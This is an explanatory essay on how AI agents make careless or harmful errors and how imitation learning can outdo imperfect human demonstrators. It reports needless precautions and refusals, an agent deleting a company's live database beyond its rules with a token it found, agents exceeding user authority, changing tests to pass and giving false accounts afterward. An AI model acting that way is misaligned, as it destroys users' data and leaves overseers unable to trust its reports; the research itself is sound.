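An agent acts by writing calls to tools, for example to look up a contact. When a call fails, the software usually adds the call and its error message to the text the model reads next. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this made all six small models it tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to write the same call again. When the models chose between the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. At temperature 0, the models would have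 written exactly the failed call in 19% of cases after the attempt and in none before it.

Gumaan then separated the effect of the call's text from the effect of learning that it had failed. Write p₀ for the probability of the call before the attempt, p_f for its probability after the call and its error message, and p_n for its probability after the call and a neutral reply such as "Call recorded." Then

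log p_f − log p₀ = (log p_n − log p₀) + (log p_f − log p_n)

The first bracket measures the effect of having the call in view, and the second measures what the error message adds. On office tasks such as finding contacts and writing files, the total averaged 17.4 in natural logarithms, with 83% of it from the first bracket. The error message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool again. In a separate test on repairing programs, the message made repetition slightly less likely, but the text had a far larger effect.

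Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, and neither did telling the model not to repeat failed calls. Replacing the failed call with a short note that an attempt had failed removed most of the effect.

Gumaan also let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks by itself at temperature 0. With the usual record of failures, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier ones. Deleting the failed call raised this to 80%, because the model then saw exactly the same text as before and wrote the same call. Hiding earlier turns didn't cause this problem for Sinha and colleagues, because each turn of their task brought a new word. Blocking the failed text during sampling cut exact repeats to 8%, but the model completed no more tasks than before.

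### A careless author or copied text?

There are two main explanations for why errors in view lead to more errors. One is that the errors in view are evidence of a careless author, so the most probable continuation is more careless work. The other is that models tend to copy recent text, regardless of quality. A model imitating a careless author should make errors of many kinds, including new ones, while a model copying recent text should reproduce the particular errors in view.

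Gumaan's results strongly favour copying, at least in small models. One test scored the probability of a wrong call after the record showed a different wrong call failing. If the models treated any failure as a sign of a careless author, that probability should have risen nearly as much as when the record showed the same call failing. Most of the increase disappeared instead, even though the two calls shared much of their text.

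Cheng and colleagues found a looser kind of copying in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Researchers can draw a solution as a tree of operations and count the edits needed to turn one solution into another. After seeing a failed attempt, models wrote solutions that were fewer edits away from it than those they wrote from scratch. They were reusing parts of its structure, which the careless-author explanation doesn't predict.

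Copying explains the Codex results less well. The buggy examples solved different problems from the one Codex was given, so it usually couldn't have introduced a bug just by repeating a line. Copying also doesn't readily explain why the gap widened with model size, since Gumaan found that larger models from the same family copied less. A better predictor, though, should be quicker to detect that the code above is poor and to continue with similar code. The running sums also required a new total at each turn. Accuracy on them fell gradually as the share of errors rose, as it would if each error added to the evidence of carelessness.

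But a model could continue the wrong sums without representing a careless person. A list of wrong totals is also evidence that the text isn't recording addition, and the model could learn that pattern alone. Sinha and colleagues describe the effect as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors", but their experiment doesn't show whether the model is adopting a personality or following a pattern in the text. A more direct test would keep the same errors in view and change who made them, for example by presenting the earlier code as a student's and asking for the teacher's version.

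A model's earlier answer can influence its later answers to different questions, even without any text to copy. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) compared conversations that differed in a single token of the model's earlier answer, and found that this token shifted the later answers. Most of the influence passed through one direction in the model's internal activity, which was the same across topics. Holding that direction at its average value left at most 17% of the influence. The study concerns consistency with an earlier answer rather than carelessness.

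Both explanations are probably right for different cases. Copying explains why small agents get stuck on one failed call, but Codex's new bugs can only be explained if the model infers something broader from the context. Removing or blocking the failed text deals with copying, but a model that continues in a careless style needs training that favours correct work over likely text.

### Which error rate?

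A model's error rate therefore depends on what it has just read. On the same 21 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B was wrong 41% of the time when it started fresh and 79% of the time after one failed attempt.

Even if the prompt doesn't change, a model's error rate can depend on the length of the task. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% of steps after that. Its average error rate is about 1.2% in tasks of 10 steps, 2.5% in tasks of 100 steps and 4.6% in tasks of 1,000 steps. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, the same as for a model that always errs 1% of the time. The rate before the first error matters most if a single error ruins the task, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, but if errors can be repaired, the higher rate after the first one determines how much there is to repair.

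A short test with clean prompts also can't show whether a model or a person would be more careful over a whole job. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, as Sinha and colleagues point out, while the models they tested without reasoning got worse. A model could therefore make fewer errors than a person in the first ten steps and more in the next hundred.

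## Do AI agents take careless, harmful actions as often as people do?

No known study directly compares how often AI agents and people take careless, harmful actions. Such a study would give both the same jobs and the same access to files, accounts and tools, then compare how often, per opportunity, each took a harmful action that the job didn't require. The existing evidence is accident reports, tests of agents without a human control group, and studies of people doing other work.

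### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has to count opportunities for error as well as errors, because agents do so much in a short time. In an invented example, an agent wrongly deletes 20 files in a month and a programmer wrongly deletes two. If the agent ran 100,000 commands that could have deleted something and the programmer ran 1,000, the agent made ten times as many errors, but its error rate was 0.02%, a tenth of the programmer's 0.2%.

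A fair comparison needs to give people and agents the same access, because safeguards can depend on how a request is made. A website might make a person type a database's name before deleting it, while an agent that sends the request directly to the server gets no warning. Both also need enough information to foresee the harm, or the test would partly measure luck. Researchers also have to count needless caution, since an agent that asks permission before every step will rarely do damage but isn't very useful.

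If harmful actions are rare, the experiment also has to be large. To have an 80% chance of telling two error rates p₁ and p₂ apart at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

opportunities. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, that is about 23,500 per group, which is affordable for agents but expensive for people.

The closest comparisons use pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *VeeReview* (2026) matches agents' pull requests with human ones from the same projects and looks for evidence that someone tested the change. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. Named pieces of code, such as functions, had a higher turnover when agents added them (7.3%, against 4.1% for people's). Those that later disappeared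 had lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 for people's. This may reflect poorer code or shorter-lived tasks. Neither turnover nor bug rates show how often agents do harm while they work, because a pull request doesn't record every command that led to it.

### How an agent deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. About 30 hours later, the founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

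The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, it came across a login credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed a token, a code that lets a program use an account, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says the company didn't know it could also delete data.

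The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's software deleted it without requiring confirmation. This erased the live data and the backups that Railway listed for the volume. All this took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

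Railway later recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests. The token gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available, but Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. According to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds AI agent deletes company database*, some people blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, and Crane replied that the agent had found the token by itself.

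The deletion meets part of the definition of a consequence-blind action. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that deleting a volume is irreversible and that it had guessed, without checking, that only the staging environment would be affected. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused its action, but this one shows that the model could state the relevant fact when asked. The agent apparently didn't know that the volume held live data. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in both environments, so a hurried programmer might have made the same mistake.

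Abdelwahab argues that people understand the difference between staging and production, and that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. That may often be true, but he gives no figures for people or agents.

### Why accident reports don't give a rate

PocketOS was not an isolated case. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described weaknesses that hadn't yet caused any harm. Among the 207 accidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deletion, and 17% leaked secrets.

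Some of the accidents look like human slips. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but on many systems an unquoted tilde means the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. Other accidents would be stranger coming from a person, such as deleting files when asked to archive them. In the reports that showed how the agent responded, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss.

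Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, started from 16,586 reports on the public issue pages of 13 coding models and tools. They confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them high or critical. Data loss occurred in 170. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a small database for development, and the agent chose an enterprise version at $375 a month without checking the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, but the setup should have cost about $30.

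Of the 16,586 issue reports, 547 (3.3%) describe a safety failure. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail, because people don't file a report when a job goes well, and no one knows what share of accidents they report. Suppose the 158 accidents in Zhong and colleagues' collection came from 10 million sessions. If users reported every accident, the rate would be about 1 in 63,000 sessions, but if they reported only one in 1,000, it would be about 1 in 63.

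The reports may not show which failures are most common either. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and questioned 73 experienced users. They concluded that neither the posts nor users' unprompted recall could reliably show how common each failure was. Users often remembered a failure only when they read a description of it, and the failures they considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. An oversized database, like the one that went unnoticed for six months, is harder to notice than a deleted one.

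### Tests that count every run

In controlled tests, researchers know how many times each agent ran, so they can calculate how often it misbehaved. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents ordinary jobs in copies of 115 real projects and checked what else the agents did. It tested ten combinations of an agent program and a model. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were about a year old. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the ten.

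| What the agent did | Writing functions | Moving or deleting files | Running or testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file it wasn't asked to delete | 0–0.5% | 3.5–24% | 0–3.5% |
| Changed an unrelated file | 0–3% | 0–22% | 0–30% |
| Left behind a file nobody asked for | 0–10% | 0–7% | 3–79% |
| Changed the computer's setup unnecessarily | 0–10% | 1–16% | 0.5–53% |
| Used excessive computing resources | 0–35% | 0–15% | 0–19% |
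| Read too few or too many files | 22–33% | 19–68% | 51–99% |

Many of these actions do little harm. A leftover test script is a nuisance, and the last row includes even reading one file too many. The figures for deletion are the most relevant here, and they were high only when the job involved moving or deleting files. In some of these jobs, the agent had to find and remove a file that didn't belong, and agents sometimes removed the wrong one without checking which other files depended on it.

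In a second test, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, a figure that has been widely reported. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built the test's 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of an agent doing something its user hadn't authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it read a forum for help. The agent posts some of the user's private code in a reply, and then correctly explains how to fix the error. The test counts this as both a completed task and an overstep.

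The agent could complete every task without overstepping, but nothing blocked it from doing so. It could also ask a simulated user questions. The researchers ran the tasks with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The share of runs in which the agent overstepped ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in one setup to 26.6% for GLM 5.3. Another model decided whether the agent had overstepped, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with it on 97.

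The most informative comparison used 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. An agent that took consequences into account should overstep much less often when harm would follow. Agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when it would cause direct harm and 20.8% of the time when it wouldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Only one of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was clearly more careful when overstepping would cause direct harm. This is close to a direct test of consequence-blindness, but the researchers didn't check whether each model could have predicted the harm if asked.

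Zhang and colleagues tested agents on tasks taken from situations in which an agent had already overstepped. The error rate in such situations can be far higher than in ordinary work, as with collections of recorded bugs, so the results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. But the test could also have missed some oversteps, because it checked only for the particular one listed for each task.

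Rates of unsafe behaviour by AI agents vary widely across similar tests. In *OSGuard* (2026), which added hidden risks to everyday computer tasks, agents reached the goal in an unsafe way in 37.8% of runs and did worst when the risk was overwriting or deleting something. A guardrail meant to catch such actions prevented only two of the unsafe runs and also stopped a safe one. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks with apparently harmless requests, but the models it tested are now old. Much of this variation must come from the choice of tasks. None of these tests reports how people would do on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether agents act unsafely more often than a typical employee would.

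### Needless caution

Agents also take unnecessary precautions. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 pairs of programming tasks, where the two tasks in each pair differ by a single fact. For example, the project's files in one version might show that a program can regenerate some data at any time, which makes a backup pointless. The other version omits or reverses that fact.

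Eight models took a precaution in 24% of runs on average when a fact showed it was unnecessary, compared with 48% when that fact was absent, so they responded to the evidence only partly. The rate of needless caution ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. When the fact was that someone else was already responsible for a check, the models still did the check about as often as they did without that information.

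The same model can be both too careless and too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol took needless precautions in 21% of these runs and overstepped its authority in about 15% of Zhang and colleagues' runs. Making such a model more cautious in general might make it overstep less often but take more needless precautions.

The study's 20 experienced developers rated the agents' work but didn't do the tasks themselves. Their average satisfaction was 2.6 out of 5 for runs with a needless precaution and 3.9 for runs without one. Luo and colleagues therefore show that developers dislike such precautions, but they did not measure how often developers take them. The same pairs of tasks could provide a human baseline if some developers did one version of each task and others did the other.

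### How often people err

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which assigns a probability to each kind of human error. An operator who ticks off the steps of a short written procedure leaves out any given step about once in 1,000 times. The rate rises to about 1 in 100 when the procedure is long and the operator doesn't tick off steps, and to about 1 in 20 when the operator doesn't use the written procedure at all. An operator choosing among controls that look the same except for their labels picks the wrong one about 3 times in 1,000.

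Many of these figures rest partly on expert judgement, and the handbook gives wide margins of uncertainty. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) notes that traditional models of this kind are static, although error rates change with mental load, task complexity and environmental stress.

The handbook's error rates also can't be compared directly with the agents' rates, because the handbook gives errors per step, while the agent tests measure the share of runs with at least one error. Someone who picks the wrong control 3 times in 1,000 would do so at least once in 19% of jobs with 71 choices, since 1 − 0.997^71 is about 0.19. The match with the agents' 19.2% is meaningless, because the number 71 is arbitrary and turning the wrong switch is a different kind of error from posting private code on a forum.

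A more relevant human behaviour is approving an agent's actions without checking them. Many agent programs ask the user before running a command or opening a sensitive file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions, and 61% of them said they often approved at least one type without close review.

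Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. But the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents.

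The survey relies on developers' own reports of their habits, and most of the actions they approved were probably harmless, so it doesn't measure how often developers approve harmful ones. It does complicate the comparison between people and agents, because if an agent proposes a harmful command and a developer approves it without reading it, both have made an error. A control group would therefore need to include people doing the job without an agent.

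### Judging an action unsafe and still preferring it

In the PocketOS case, the agent said only afterwards that the deletion had broken its rules. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested whether a model can recognise that an action breaks the rules and still prefer it. They used three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model read about a simulated workplace situation in which an action was possible but against the stated policy. In one version of the test, the model judged whether to allow or block the action, and in the other it chose its next action from a list that included the forbidden one.

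The researchers measured the model's preference for the forbidden action as

m = ℓ(forbidden) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative)

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text of an action, adjusted for length, and the sum covers all the permitted alternatives. A higher m means a stronger preference for the forbidden action. All three models sometimes judged correctly that the action should be blocked and still preferred it.

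One possible reason is that the model loses information about the rule when it switches from judging actions to choosing them. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell forbidden actions from permitted ones using the model's internal activity during the judging task, then applied it unchanged to the activity during the choosing task. Its best scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the model's activity still contained much of the information about which actions were forbidden.

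The model seems to make little use of its judgement that an action is forbidden when choosing what to do. The researchers pushed its internal activity in the direction that makes it judge an action as forbidden. This reliably changed the model's judgement, but the push had only 1% to 4% as much effect on its choice of action as an equally large push in a direction found from the choices themselves. Training a model to recognise unsafe actions may therefore do little to stop it from taking them.

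The study doesn't measure how often this happens in real use. It scored the models' preferences without letting them carry out the actions, and the strongest current models may behave differently. People can have a similar gap between concern and action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but more concerned developers were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting an agent's access.

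### Imitation, rewards or missing information?

An agent's harmful action could be an error it learned from human text. Online instructions often solve a problem by deleting something and starting again. That is reasonable in a test setup, but a model that learned it from people might do the same to a live database. None of these studies compared models trained with and without such text, so they can't show that imitation caused any of the accidents. Anything that writes commands can mishandle a tilde, so the deleted home directory's resemblance to a human slip is only weak evidence of imitation.

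Another possibility is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, whatever else they do. If the score depends only on whether the final tests pass, deleting an obstacle doesn't lower it. Zhong and colleagues' collection includes agents that changed a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 19% of the completed runs included an overstep, and a score based on completion would have rewarded those runs. A score based only on passing tests would also miss needless caution, since 93% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution in *ParanoiaEval* still passed their tests.

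That doesn't prove such rewards cause overstepping. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and agent program in Zhang and colleagues' test, those that completed more tasks were no more likely to overstep. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, leaving little variation to compare.

Missing information is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because researchers can supply it and see whether agents behave better. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the goal. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0%, compared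 with 21.6% in the other runs). The agents chose when to ask, so some of this difference may come from the kind of task.

Agents can also lose information during a job. Many agent programs shorten a conversation when it grows too long, and in 28 of the 290 reports this removed an instruction that the agent later broke. In 38 reports, though, the agent ignored an instruction without any such explanation. More reasoning barely changed the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. If agents had the relevant facts but failed to think them through, more reasoning should have helped.

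How often an agent misbehaves also depends on the program that runs the model. When Do and colleagues asked agents to run or test code, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the computer's setup unnecessarily in 53% of runs in one agent program, 11% in another and 5% in a third. The model had learned from the same human text each time, so imitation alone can't explain the difference. Adding written rules about careful behaviour to the prompt barely changed the average rate of misbehaviour in the second program (from 12.8% to 13.0%). Giving the agent a few rules chosen for the task, along with narrower tools such as one that can edit only a single function, cut the rate to 6.1%.

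## How can a learner do better than careless demonstrators?

Rules and narrower tools can restrict an agent without changing what it learned from people. Training can change what it learned, but a record of what people did doesn't show which actions were good, so the learner needs some other sign of that.

### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

A learner can try to work out what a demonstrator wanted and then pursue that goal itself, instead of copying the demonstrator's actions. Researchers call the first step inverse reinforcement learning. It produces a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. If a driver who wants to get home safely sometimes clips the kerb, a learner that has inferred the goal could drive home without clipping it.

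Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goal. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what the person wants into actions, and it includes all of the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce that same behaviour.

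Suppose an administrator always empties directories without checking them, and sometimes destroys files that colleagues need. Perhaps they want to keep those files but don't think ahead. Perhaps they care only about finishing quickly, and plan perfectly. Or perhaps they want the job to take as long as possible, and always choose the action that serves this goal worst. All three explanations predict the same actions, so watching for longer won't show which is right. But a learner that accepted the first explanation would start checking directories, while one that accepted the second would not.

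Choosing the simplest description of a person's behaviour doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest descriptions include one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, and one in which the person wants exactly what they do at every moment. Reversing both the goal and the planner, which turns goals into actions, gives the same behaviour and makes a description hardly any longer. They also argue, without a full proof, that the description most of us would accept is more complicated, because it must specify each human bias and its strength. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people err that can't be learned from their behaviour alone.

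The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often:

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ_b e^(βQ(b))

Here Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after action a if they act as well as possible from then on, and β measures how reliably they pick the better action. If Q is 1 higher for checking a directory than for not checking, a person with β = 1 checks 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 checks 99% of the time. An observer can infer what the person values from these frequencies.

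The model handles random errors well, but it treats a common bad habit as a preference. If 55% of administrators skip the check, the model assigns skipping a value about 0.2/β higher than checking, since ln(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. A learner that always took the higher-valued action would then never check.

### Learning from ranked attempts

People who can't do a task well can often still tell which of two attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method on such judgements, called T-REX. It starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give every moment a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If two demonstrations have totals R(A) and R(B), the network's probability that B is the better one is

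P(B better than A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

When the ranking puts B higher, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the network gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1. The probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the totals to 1 for A and 3 for B, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Developers use the same kind of loss to train reward models for language.

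A second program then practises the task by reinforcement learning, using the learned reward as its score. The program can beat the best demonstration because the reward can be higher for a better performance than any demonstrator gave. If the demonstrators in a racing game overtook 10, 30 and 80 cars, a reward that grows with each car overtaken would be higher for 500 cars than for 80.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations of each from partly trained programs and the score hidden from the learner. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. A program that cloned the demonstrations scored below their average in every game. When the demonstrations came from novice human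 players and were ranked by their real scores, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked well when random swaps had put about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Paid volunteers who compared videos of the Atari demonstrations judged 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

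These tests don't show what happens when everyone who ranks the attempts overlooks the same harm. If people ranked an agent's work by whether it finished the job, and never noticed that it had deleted a backup, the learned reward wouldn't penalize deleting backups. Ranking still requires an assumption about how people err, but the people are now judges instead of demonstrators. That is an improvement when people judge more carefully than they act, as the bus driver in Wales might have done if he had watched a film of himself approaching the bridge.

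### Rankings made with noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for human rankings with a method called D-REX. It first clones the demonstrators, then replaces some of the clone's actions with random ones. D-REX assumes that attempts with more random actions are worse, ranks them accordingly, and learns a reward from the ranking, as T-REX does.

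Suppose the clone picks the right action with probability c from n possible actions, and the program replaces its choice with a random one with probability ε. The error rate is then

(1 − c)(1 − ε) + ε(1 − 1/n)

With ten actions and a clone that chooses correctly with probability c = 0.8, the error rate is 20% without noise, 55% when half the actions are random (ε = 0.5), and 90% when all of them are. Noise raises the error rate only where the clone does better than chance (c > 1/n, for n actions), and lowers it where the clone does worse.

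The formula uses a single value of c for all situations, but people make more errors in some situations than in others. A driver might handle a route well but always take one bend too fast. Random steering would make most of the journey worse, so ranking whole journeys by noise would still order them correctly. But the speeding would appear in every noise-free journey and less often in noisier ones, so the network could learn to reward it.

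D-REX was tested on two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration in all of them except Pong, where it lost by 9.5 points on average although the demonstrator had won by 3.7. In Q*bert it found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, which shows that a learner can outscore its demonstrators without playing in a way they would recognise as better.

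Brown and colleagues also worked out when a learner is certain to beat its demonstrators, for rewards that are weighted sums of features of the situation. A simplified form of the condition, for a learner that has practised enough to behave almost as well as possible, is

G > 2e / (1 − γ)

G is the amount by which the demonstrators fall short of the best possible total, e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a perfect performer earns 1 per step, for a weighted total of 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the right-hand side is 2. The learner is then sure to beat demonstrators who earn 80, but not demonstrators who earn 99. The condition is therefore harder to meet with competent people who make occasional slips than with poor demonstrators.

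*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimated how performance changes with noise, instead of only ranking noisier behavior as worse, and improved on D-REX by 87.5% on average in three robotics tasks. According to *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023), a follow-up study found that this method could surpass its demonstrations mainly because it assumed that noise worsens performance, not because of the particular form of the reward.

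*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) compares rankings with the Boltzmann model. Its method, B-REX, finds a range of reward functions that fit a ranking, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning finds a range that fit the actions under the Boltzmann model. The paper tests both on 100 random six-by-six grids. The table shows the policy loss, which is how much less reward the learner earned than the best possible behaviour would have.

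| Method and demonstrations | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, random walks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| B-REX, random walks with a correct ranking | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, perfect demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |

With 30 ranked random walks, B-REX did as well as Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did with 30 perfect demonstrations. The latter hardly improved with more random walks, because it assumed that the walker nearly always chose the best action (β was 50). This is an extreme test, since people are much better than random and rankings are rarely perfect. Ranking the walks also worked better than sorting them into good and bad. With 20 walks, a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that used those labels had a loss of 0.843 at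 best, compared with 0.006 for B-REX.

### Giving careless actions less weight

A learner can also go on imitating people but pay less attention to their worse actions. Weighted behaviour cloning multiplies each action's loss by a weight, w. In the earlier example, where people take a careless action 2% of the time, the loss becomes

L(q) = −0.02w log q − 0.98 log(1 − q)

if the careful action has a weight of 1. The minimum is now at q = 0.02w / (0.02w + 0.98). A weight of 0.1 cuts the learned rate of the careless action from 2% to about 0.2%, and a weight of 0 removes it.

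The difficulty is finding how much weight to give each demonstration. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) used confidence scores that describe the quality of demonstrations, and found that scoring a small portion of them was enough to improve imitation significantly. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (Cao and Sadigh, 2021) weighted demonstrations by their results and by whether the learner could carry them out, since a robot arm with three joints can't copy everything an arm with seven can do. This method requires the total reward that each demonstration earned.

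Some methods estimate the weights without any such information, but like voting, they tend to favor the majority. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that when most demonstrations are poor, the estimated confidence is likely to drift towards them.

*Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ILMAR, a method that weights individual actions instead of whole demonstrations. ILMAR uses a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. It trains a ranker to estimate which of two actions is better in a given situation, assuming that experts act better than the learner and that everyone acts better than chance. An action in the mixed set gets a positive weight only if the ranker estimates that it is more likely than not to be better than the learner's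 own action.

ILMAR favors demonstrated actions with a positive advantage, meaning those that should turn out better than the learner's usual action in the same situation. Earlier methods favored actions that resembled an expert's, so they discarded many others that were still better than the learner's. ILMAR can learn from a mediocre demonstrator at first, then ignore that demonstrator once the learner has improved.

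After each update, ILMAR also measures how well the learner predicts the experts' actions and adjusts the ranker to improve those predictions. It can therefore filter out the mixed group's errors, but not the experts'. If every expert skips the same safety check, the ranker learns to favor skipping it.

### Correcting the learner

Even good weights don't help in situations that no demonstrator faced, which is where errors start to compound. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger method, the learner acts, and a person says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The learner is then retrained with these answers added to its training data, and the process repeats. In a common variant, the person watches and takes over only when something goes wrong.

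The learner then imitates the corrector, so it can pick up the corrector's bad habits. The corrector can also miss errors. This is a real danger with AI agents, because many developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey approved actions without close review. Brown and colleagues mention extensions of DAgger that hand control to the person when the learner seems likely to act very differently from them, so the person's attention goes where it matters most.

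Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used such corrections on a large scale. Its researchers point out in π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) that taking over from a robot disrupts the task, that even experts don't correct consistently, and that corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and rely on the results of the robot's own attempts for the rest.

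### Learning which actions helped

Their method, RECAP, trains a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks. It then practises a particular task, sometimes with a person ready to take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

A mark for the whole attempt doesn't show which action caused a failure. To find out, Amin and colleagues train a second model, the value function, to predict from the camera images how an attempt will end. Each step costs one point and a failure costs a large number of points. The value of a moment is therefore minus the number of steps left before success, or a very low number if failure is likely. The advantage of what the robot does over the next N steps is

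A = (reward over those N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

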